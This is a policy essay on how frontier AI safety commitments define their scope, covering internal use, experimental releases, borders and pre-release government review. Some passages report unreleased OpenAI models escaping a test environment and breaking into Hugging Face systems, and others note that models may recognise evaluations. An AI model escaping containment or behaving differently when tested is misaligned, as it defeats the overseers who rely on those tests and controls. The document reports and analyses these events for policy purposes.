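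Google tests its models for signs that they are near these levels. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each level to flag models that might cross it before the next assessment. Before releasing a model that has reached a level, Google has to judge whether its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

Only Google and the testers it gives access to can check the results properly. A test may also underestimate the model's abilities, because testers have to find the prompts and tools that bring them out fully, and a company in a hurry has little reason to look. The model may behave differently if it recognises the test. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest large model is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier ones, though the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

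A capability level should stay relevant longer than a compute threshold, since help with a nerve agent will be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026. However, when Google assesses the resulting risk, it may take into account what other public models can do, on the grounds that its own release adds little danger if a rival already offers the same capability with few safeguards. This reasoning holds for each company's release considered alone, but if every company follows it, the least careful one lowers the standard for all of them.

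A company also can't know whether a model has a dangerous capability until it has tested the model, so it needs an easier way of choosing what to test. Google's framework applies to frontier models, which it defines partly as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". This definition again relies on a comparison with the company's own best model, although "near" makes it wider than the White House's September wording. On the invented scale, A's 95 would probably count. Google "may" also screen weaker models to see if they need a full assessment.

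### Models in use before their public release

The White House commitments tie testing and safety reports to public releases. Only the promise to protect weights from theft covers unreleased models. A signatory could therefore use a powerful model internally without testing it and still keep its promises on testing.

This gap seemed modest when the companies signed in 2023, because an unreleased chatbot could do little by itself. It matters more now that developers give models access to their own code and computers. Google's engineers used Gemini 4 Argon every day for debugging and large code migrations before its public release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* adds that Google had used it to save memory across its data centres.

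Google's framework covers some internal deployment. It does not require safeguards against misuse by employees, which is fairly reasonable, because they are fewer and easier to trace than the public. For models that could undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research, the framework also covers "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security systems. Google decides which uses are high-risk. The only fixed deadline for a full capability assessment is the first release outside the company, and Google may skip the assessment for small, low-risk releases to trusted testers.

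The best evidence that the gap matters is an incident in July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident, but it had not applied them to the unreleased models. These models were in testing rather than in internal use, but a promise about public releases covers neither.

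### Gemini 2.5 Pro and "experimental" releases

A company can also make a model public while denying that it has fully released it. On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, and it published nothing about safety testing. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said nine days later that there was no *model card*, the document that describes a model and its tests, because the release was experimental.

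Nolan and Kahn concluded that the July 2023 wording almost certainly covered the model, because Google had said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published a six-page model card three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

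The accusation of lateness is weaker than it looks, because the White House text commits companies to publish reports on significant public releases but sets no deadline. A report three weeks or three months late arguably satisfies it. Google's excuse is harder to defend, because anyone could use the model, whatever it was called, and Google controlled the label. In a later version of the card, Google changed the label from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)".

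The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would settle whether experimental releases count as deployment, but it would also confirm that internal use does not, even though some of the more serious risks now arise there.

Google's practice has improved since then. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), and the model card has the same date. The card has 14 pages and the accompanying safety and security report has 217, by thezvi's count. The current framework also treats any release outside Google as an external deployment, so a free experimental model would need a capability assessment before release.

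The voluntary commitments are only part of the reason Google wrote this material down. The EU and three American states now have laws on frontier models that would have required much of it anyway.

### GPT-4.1 and models below the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a *system card*, its name for a safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks.

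The argument fits the July 2023 wording well. Willison (2025) noted in *GPT-4.1* that the model beat OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks, but the commitment applies to models that are more powerful overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public and probably stronger. OpenAI therefore most likely kept its promise, even though it gave developers a new and widely useful model without the usual report.

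However, a model can be less capable than its rivals and still be less safe than the one it replaces. CyberScoop reported that the AI security firm SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to wander off topic and allow deliberate misuse. The result concerns how well the model kept to limits a business had set. It is not evidence that GPT-4.1 could help anyone build a weapon, the kind of danger that frontier rules mostly address, but customers deciding whether to switch models would still have wanted to know about it.

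OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026. It now publishes a system card for its leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, and adds to earlier cards when it releases a new version. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and says the model's safeguards are largely the same as its predecessors'. But GPT-5.2 was a flagship model, so this doesn't show whether OpenAI would publish a card for another model it considered below the frontier.

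### Smaller versions, updates and products built on a model

Companies usually sell a large model alongside smaller, cheaper ones. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on the safety assessment of the larger Gemini 3 Pro. Google reasons that since Pro did not reach any critical capability level, Flash, which is less capable, can't have reached one either. This reasoning is sound for capabilities if Flash is weaker in each dangerous area and not just on average. It doesn't apply to safeguards, which can be worse in a smaller model, so Google tests those separately.

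Updates are harder to cover because many small improvements can add up. Suppose company A raises its model's score from 100 to 110, one point a month. The White House promises cover only "significant" new releases, and A could plausibly deny that any one of these updates was significant. Google's framework deals with this better because it compares each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains accumulate until they require another. But Google still decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

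*Fine-tuning* means training a model further, often on a small set of examples for a particular job. It can add a skill or weaken a safeguard, sometimes very cheaply. When a customer does the fine-tuning, the new version belongs to a company that may not have signed any commitment. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered fine-tuned versions of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This would have included large rivals building on each other's models, but a criminal who removed a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars would have been far below both limits.

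An *agent* is a program that lets a model plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. These tools can greatly increase what a model can do. On the invented scale, B's 85-point model, run as an agent, might complete tasks that otherwise need a model scoring 95. A rule with a threshold of 90 would not cover it if the rule tested the model without tools. Caputo points out that the EU's AI Act has a version of this problem, because its frontier rules refer to models rather than systems or agents.

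In its framework, Google asks testers to give a model suitable tools and extra computing power, to imitate the systems that people will probably build with it. This helps with agents that Google can foresee, but it is much harder to test for agents that customers invent a year later.

It can be unclear whether a commitment covers a developer's agents as well as its models. Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, early in 2025 and published its system card weeks later. Parts of the White House text cover "models or systems", which makes clear that such a product can be in scope.

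### Whether the narrower scope is worth the losses

Limiting a commitment to certain models means that a company doesn't have to scrutinize its harmless products as closely as its dangerous ones. This spares a large company considerable work. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 27 cards that the company published or updated in 2026 up to early November. One is for Gemini 4 Argon, and others are for models that compose music, control robots or turn text into numbers for a search engine.

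Google publishes short cards for its less capable models and a long report for the most capable one. This seems about right, and it suggests that a commitment doesn't have to impose full duties on some models and none on the rest. GPT-4.1 would have been much less controversial if OpenAI had published three pages on it.

A high compute threshold exempts small firms, much as a high spending threshold does. Toner and Fist noted in 2023 that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Both thresholds share the weakness that small firms can build equally capable models once the cost falls.

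Some of these losses matter more than others, and product scope does not cause all of them. The gaps for internal and experimental use arise because commitments tie duties to public release. A commitment could cover the same models but require tests as soon as training ended, which would close most of those gaps without adding any small firms or harmless products. These gaps are probably the most serious, since the worst known incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models.

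Fine-tuned versions and agents are harder for a commitment to cover, because people outside the company build many of them after it has finished its tests. The developer of a closed model can at least monitor how customers use it and cut off their access. Its commitment would have to cover that continuing supervision as well as the model it tested at launch.

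## Commitments and national borders

Governments' power over companies and sales is mostly limited to their own borders, but AI models cross borders easily. A developer in California can serve a customer in Kenya from a data centre in Finland, and anyone with enough storage can copy an open-weight model. The scope of a national or regional commitment therefore depends heavily on whether it applies to developers headquartered in that country or region, to data centres located there or to sales made there.

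### Headquarters, data centres and markets

A commitment tied to where a company is headquartered covers its conduct wherever it trains and sells its models. It works equally well for models customers use online and models they download, because it applies to what the developer does before release. The home government also has more power over the company than any other government.

In June 2026, export controls barred only foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it initially shut the models down worldwide, including for Americans, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*.

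This approach leaves out foreign developers, even if their models are just as easy to get. Companies can also move abroad, as several Chinese start-ups have done, including Manus, which Meta bought for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, so a determined government can sometimes still reach a company that has left. But the agency used legal powers, which a voluntary commitment doesn't provide.

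A commitment could instead apply according to where a developer trains or runs its models. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, which is hard to hide, and the commitment would cover foreign developers that rent computers in the country. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar legal rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. But a developer can rent computers in another country for its next model, and people who download a model can run it on their own machines. None of the main commitments since 2023 defines its scope by the location of data centres.

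A promise that applies to a market covers both domestic and foreign developers that sell there. Keeping it depends on knowing where the customers are. A developer can turn away users whose network address or payment card comes from a particular country, but some will get in through a server abroad. A business can also run a model outside the market and send only the results in. The EU's AI Act addresses this by covering AI systems whose output people use in the EU, even if the company using the system is elsewhere. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that lawmakers included this rule to stop companies from avoiding the Act this way.

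Market-based promises are harder to apply to downloadable models. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier sections, has its headquarters in Canada, trains its models in Norway and sells access to them in Japan. A Canadian, Norwegian or Japanese promise could cover it. If Larkspur stops selling in Japan, the Japanese promise no longer applies, although a few users in Osaka may still reach the models through a foreign server. If Larkspur then publishes the weights on an American website, anyone in Osaka can download a copy, and nobody knows how many copies are in Japan.

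Larkspur could publish the weights under a licence that forbids their use in Japan. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act cover the equivalent European case. If a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company takes on the duties of the model's provider. This formally closes the gap, but the second company may be a small software firm that knows little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

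### How the EU Code of Practice works

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. These companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate for that purpose.

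*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, explains that two of the Code's three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. Signatories to these chapters agree to document each model on a standard form, keep a policy for complying with copyright law, and respect website owners' instructions not to copy their material.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk, generally those above the Act's compute threshold. They write a safety framework, assess each model against it, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market. They also report serious incidents to the office, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

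A company that follows the Code can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that shows its compliance another way. Signing the Code is a smaller step than making a promise on a subject no law covers, because the company is mainly choosing how to show that it does what the law already requires.

### Who has signed the Code

In August 2025 Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code:

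- **Large American technology companies:** Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow.
- **Other North American AI developers:** Anthropic, Cohere, OpenAI and WRITER.
- **European and other organisations:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

The list has gained and lost names. For example, an April 2026 copy of the European Commission's page still included Accexible, which is no longer listed. These changes probably matter little for frontier safety, because the large companies that Kroet named are all still on the list. Most of the others are too small to train a model that the safety chapter would cover.

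xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said in July 2025 that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions overreached. It still has to meet the Act's copyright and transparency duties, but has to show by other means that it does so. For an agreement about severe risks, this is the better chapter to have signed.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. On 18 July 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the Act. He also argued that it would slow frontier model development in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on those models. He pointed out that more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to delay the rules.

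Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is the weaker one, because a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what the Commission will accept. His complaint about scope is more plausible, because the Code turns general duties in the Act into specific practices, such as bringing in outside evaluators, and a company might reasonably think the law allows other ways of meeting those duties. But Meta remained free to use other methods, so the disagreement doesn't explain why the Code would slow anything down for companies that didn't sign.

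Meta does not object to every European code. In 2026 it signed a separate one on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

No major Chinese developer has signed the General-Purpose AI Code or the labelling code, which has about 190 signatories. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese company to sign the labelling code. The article argues that Chinese developers may run into Chinese limits on sending frontier weights abroad if they sign and expand in Europe, but face higher compliance costs and lose influence over the rules if they don't. Those limits were still under discussion in the summer of 2026, so they can't fully explain why no major Chinese developer had signed the General-Purpose AI Code a year earlier.

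### What companies owe without signing

Under the AI Act, a company that refuses to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI still has to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If its model poses systemic risk, it also has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the EU market by then.

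The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder, its newest model, and treats that decision as determining Meta's obligations in Europe. But if Muse Wonder is as capable as Meta says, it very likely poses systemic risk, and publishing the weights would make little difference to those obligations.

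The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules in the first year. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrections, and the Commission can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. In serious cases, the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

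According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and expected companies either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. In practice, the Code has therefore become a checklist even for companies that rejected it. Kaplan could fairly say this confirms his worry about scope.

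The number of recipients is less certain. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright alone. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* describes an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave lower figures of about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright. Her figures fit better with dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which gives a total of more than 30. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. The main advantage of a rule based on the market is that the Commission could question companies in California and China without asking either government, whether or not the companies had signed a commitment.

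Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, over the incidents in which their models escaped from test environments. Officially, the Commission had so far only sent questions and was assessing the answers.

These cases will test how far a market-based law extends. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act contains exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could still treat them as failures of risk assessment, and the Commission has asked whether they affected any organisations in the EU. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. If it doesn't apply, a company could sell models throughout Europe while the riskiest part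 of its work stayed outside European law.

The AI Office also has limited means to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a developer used.

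### The Seoul commitments

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, signatories promised to assess and manage the risks of their frontier models wherever they develop and deploy them. The promise is not tied to a particular market, so it still applies to a company that leaves a country.

The 16 original signatories came from six countries:

- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.
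- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics.
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.
- **Canada:** Cohere.
- **France:** Mistral AI.
- **China:** Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

Four more companies joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

The location of a company's headquarters still matters in one respect. The signatories agreed that if they could not publish information, they would share it with "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They also agreed that their risk thresholds should align with international agreements their home governments had joined. The full text in AGORA gives no such role to the governments of countries where the models are used. Zhipu might tell the Chinese government about a dangerous test result, and Anthropic might tell the US government, but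 neither would have to tell the British government, which helped collect the signatures.

The definition of frontier AI also leaves many signatories with few obligations. It covers only models that match or beat the most advanced ones, so Samsung or the Technology Innovation Institute could go for years without building a covered model. Every signatory still promised a safety framework by the Paris summit. A company without a frontier model could argue that it had nothing to write about, but Naver published a framework even though it was not a leading developer at the time.

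In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories as having published these frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published one, compared with three of the nine from other countries, where none of the three Chinese signatories had. The total may well be higher now, because in January 2026 California began requiring large frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

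Publishing a framework fulfills only the first part of the promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper by Lily Stelling and colleagues, scored the same number of frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the frameworks for each criterion would have scored 52%.

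The criteria were demanding, and the Seoul text didn't require companies to meet most of them, so low scores don't show that companies broke their promises. A more damaging finding is that the companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, although the Seoul signatories had promised to set thresholds in advance and, in extreme cases, to stop. Without a clear threshold, nobody outside a company can tell when it should have stopped.

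The Seoul commitments cover downloadable models, but only to a limited extent. A signatory has to assess the risks, including foreseeable misuse, before it publishes a model's weights. On the day the Technology Innovation Institute signed, the UK government published a statement in which the institute's chief executive said it was committed to making its language models open source. The institute would have to be unusually careful before each release because it could not recall the copies.

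### The G7 code and the Chinese commitments

The G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, including testing the systems before release, watching for misuse afterwards, and reporting publicly on what the systems can and cannot do. The code applies in principle to organisations anywhere, but nobody signs it, so no organisation has clearly promised to follow it.

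The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, partly solved this problem in February 2025 with a reporting scheme. Organisations answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations had taken part by the time the OECD reviewed the first round that September. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with several large Japanese companies, such as Fujitsu and NTT, that are missing from the Seoul list. The OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true. The scheme is mainly useful because companies answer the same questions, which makes omissions easier to notice.

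In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China collected safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. Much of this resembles the best practices listed in the Seoul text, but the Chinese commitments do not include any of the strongest Seoul duties, which are to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for severe risk and hold back a model that crosses one.

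The Chinese commitments cover several important developers that have signed nothing abroad. There is less evidence that the commitments have changed what those developers publish. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found safety test results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results published at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

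Those figures don't directly measure compliance. Many of the releases came before December 2024, the companies may have run tests without publishing them, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. A more informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Z.ai and MiniMax, both among the nine companies, had signed the Seoul commitments, which call for public reporting on a model's capabilities and limitations.

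The table shows how the lists overlap for some of the best-known developers. It leaves out the G7 code.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety and Security chapter only | No |
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Yes | No | Yes |
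| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| Apple | No | No | No |

Apple signed the 2023 White House commitments. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, two well-funded American start-ups that former OpenAI executives founded after the Seoul summit, are on none of the three lists and signed neither White House text. ByteDance and Moonshot AI, two of the strongest Chinese developers, are missing from both the Seoul list and the EU Code, so neither has made a promise through these texts to any government outside China about its models.

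### What one large market can change

The main benefit of tying a promise to a large market is that the promise can become legally enforceable. The EU can fine Mistral for breaking the AI Act, but no one can fine it for never publishing the framework it promised in Seoul.

A large market can also change what companies do elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term *Brussels effect* for cases where companies follow European rules worldwide because keeping two versions of a product would cost more than it saved. Safety testing seems a good candidate for this effect because a developer trains a frontier model once and then sells it in many countries. The results of tests it runs for the AI Office therefore apply equally to the model that Americans and Brazilians will use.

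There are some early signs of the effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act after its models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face is an American company, so a European reporting duty produced a report about a largely American incident. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, describes how OpenAI matched its safety, security and transparency work to the Code shortly before enforcement began. This is weaker evidence, because a company can match existing practices to a new code without changing them.

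Companies can also avoid a market's rules by staying out. When Meta released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the models that could process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision, and its dispute at the time was mainly about privacy law. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea altogether. These cases show that companies will give up European users to avoid European rules, but they don't show that safety testing alone would keep a company out.

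Withholding an open-weight model from Europe also does little to protect Europeans from it. Criminals in Europe can download the model and ignore the licence, and people elsewhere can use it to attack European targets. But law-abiding companies in Europe lose the use of it.

The other way to limit the effect of local rules is to keep a separate standard for each country. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, X announced that users everywhere would be stopped from using the Grok account to edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing. But it blocked users from generating new pictures of that kind only in countries where they were illegal. X could do this easily because it only had to vary a filter by the user's location.

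This suggests that a commitment's effect across borders depends as much on the kind of duty as on the size of the market. A company gains little by limiting tests, weight security and incident reports to one region, because these concern the model. Filters, labels and age checks are part of the service users see, and companies can easily vary them by country. A market-based commitment is therefore more likely to improve safety worldwide if it focuses on what developers do before release.

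The EU AI Act can't do much about models that never enter the EU market. Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models, and The Decoder reports that an expert panel proposed keeping the most sensitive ones for domestic use or not releasing them publicly at all. If Z.ai built such a model, it would probably have no obligations to the AI Office, even if an accident with the model could harm people in Europe. The commitments Z.ai made at the Seoul summit would still apply.

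## How coverage gaps arise when the limits combine

A commitment covers a model only if the model passes every limit in the scope clause, so several mild limits can together leave out most of the models that matter. Suppose that ten models could each help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Signatories built six of them. Four of those six pass the commitment's product test, such as a compute threshold, and the signatories sell three of those four in the market that the commitment covers:

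60% × 67% × 75% = 30%

The commitment covers three models out of ten, although no single limit excludes more than 40%. A negotiator who considered each limit separately might find them all reasonable.

The 67% and 75% in this calculation are shares of the models that passed the earlier limits. Real figures usually describe each limit separately, and multiplying those gives the right answer only if the limits are unrelated. Suppose that, of all ten models, signatories built six, seven pass the product test and eight are on sale in the market. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the commitment covers six models. If no model fails more than one test, the four, three and two failures exclude nine models and the commitment covers one.

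The overlap also determines how many models would be added by relaxing one limit. In the first example, dropping the market limit would add one model. Persuading the other developers to sign would add about two of their four models if these pass the other limits at the same rate, but none if all four are below the compute threshold.

### Why the value of coverage depends on the harm

Counting models is a sensible way to measure coverage for accidents, since each developer's model could cause one independently. If each of the ten models has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident this year, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6%. If the commitment halves the risk for the three covered models, the overall chance falls to about 8.2%.

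Other harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow as more people use the models. Suppose the three covered models have 80% of all users and the commitment halves the rate at which they give dangerous advice. Total harm then falls by about 40%, even though the commitment covers under a third of the models.

Some harms need only one unprotected model. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can ignore the popular models and use one of the other seven. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) with a low-lying island where each resident builds a sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everyone, so the other residents gain nothing by building higher.

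Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how well a model resists misuse, and the three covered models score 90 while the other seven score 20. The average, weighted by users, is 76. A criminal who can choose any model can use one that scores 20. If the signatories raise their models' scores to 99, the average rises to about 83, but misuse is no harder for the criminal.

The weakest-link measure is slightly too pessimistic. Criminals don't always know which model is the least protected, and some of the seven may be too weak to help them. It also applies only once several developers have the dangerous capability. If a covered developer reaches the capability first, its safeguards protect everyone until an uncovered developer catches up. A commitment can therefore delay misuse, which helps against cyberattacks because software companies can use the time to fix their vulnerabilities.

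### How the US testing framework works

The American framework for testing models before release began as an attempt to use that kind of lead. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities, and strictly limited its release. That warning sped up the government's work, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

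The White House invited AI executives to watch the president sign an executive order in late May, then cancelled the event after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and others lobbied against it overnight. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, but the final version cut that to 30 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four steps:

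1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified benchmark of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
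4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order's 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and that the order doesn't limit how long they can have it to themselves. A company and the government could in principle agree never to release it to anyone else. Most press accounts wrongly describe the 30 days as a review period before public release.

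The order also gave officials until 1 August to write the framework. They met the deadline after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and discussed the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch.

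These accounts may be wrong in places, because the government has not published the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that even if something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the text of the pre-release review framework, the names of its participants and its legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government provided an index of 30 records but withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners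 could have early access to a covered model.

### Which models the framework leaves out

In July, before the framework existed, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order could create coverage gaps if major developers stayed out, if the criteria were narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. The reported framework has limits of all three kinds. It covers only closed, highly capable models from developers that volunteer, and its main review comes just before launch.

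Perhaps only a few American companies have a model that qualifies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that the framework will probably affect Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything. A company can therefore take part in the framework without a covered model.

The table applies the reported limits to different kinds of model.

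| Model | Would the developer submit it? | Does it pass the product test? | Is it covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A less advanced closed model from Meta or SpaceX | Probably, if asked | Unclear | Unclear |
| An open-weight model from Nvidia | Probably, if asked | No | No |
| An open-weight model from Moonshot or DeepSeek | Almost certainly not | No | No |
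| An American model in internal use, months before launch | Perhaps | Perhaps, but officials want it later | Probably not yet |

The emphasis on models that are ready to launch is a serious weakness. In July unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still evaluating them, and a review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent that. Nolan notes that during the review, the framework requires the company to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. But those rules reportedly apply for at most 30 days, and staff may already have been using the model for months.

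The order directs officials to benchmark cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a pathogen could fall below the threshold. "National security risks" might include biological weapons, but the public can't check what the phrase means in the framework.

Secrecy can reduce coverage. Semafor reports industry concern that companies the White House didn't brief may not opt in because they know too little about the framework. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that a developer should be able to predict, before it finishes training a model, whether the model will need a review. American export rules have long worked this way. For encryption, the government published the key lengths that mattered and kept its assessment methods classified.

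The best argument for secrecy is that a detailed benchmark could show attackers which abilities the government fears most, or help developers train a model to score just below the threshold. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not which kinds of model the framework covers or which companies take part.

The secrecy also makes it hard to measure coverage. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say in September that the company had submitted its Astra model. If another company releases a model without comment, outsiders can't tell whether the government reviewed it, decided that it wasn't covered or never saw it.

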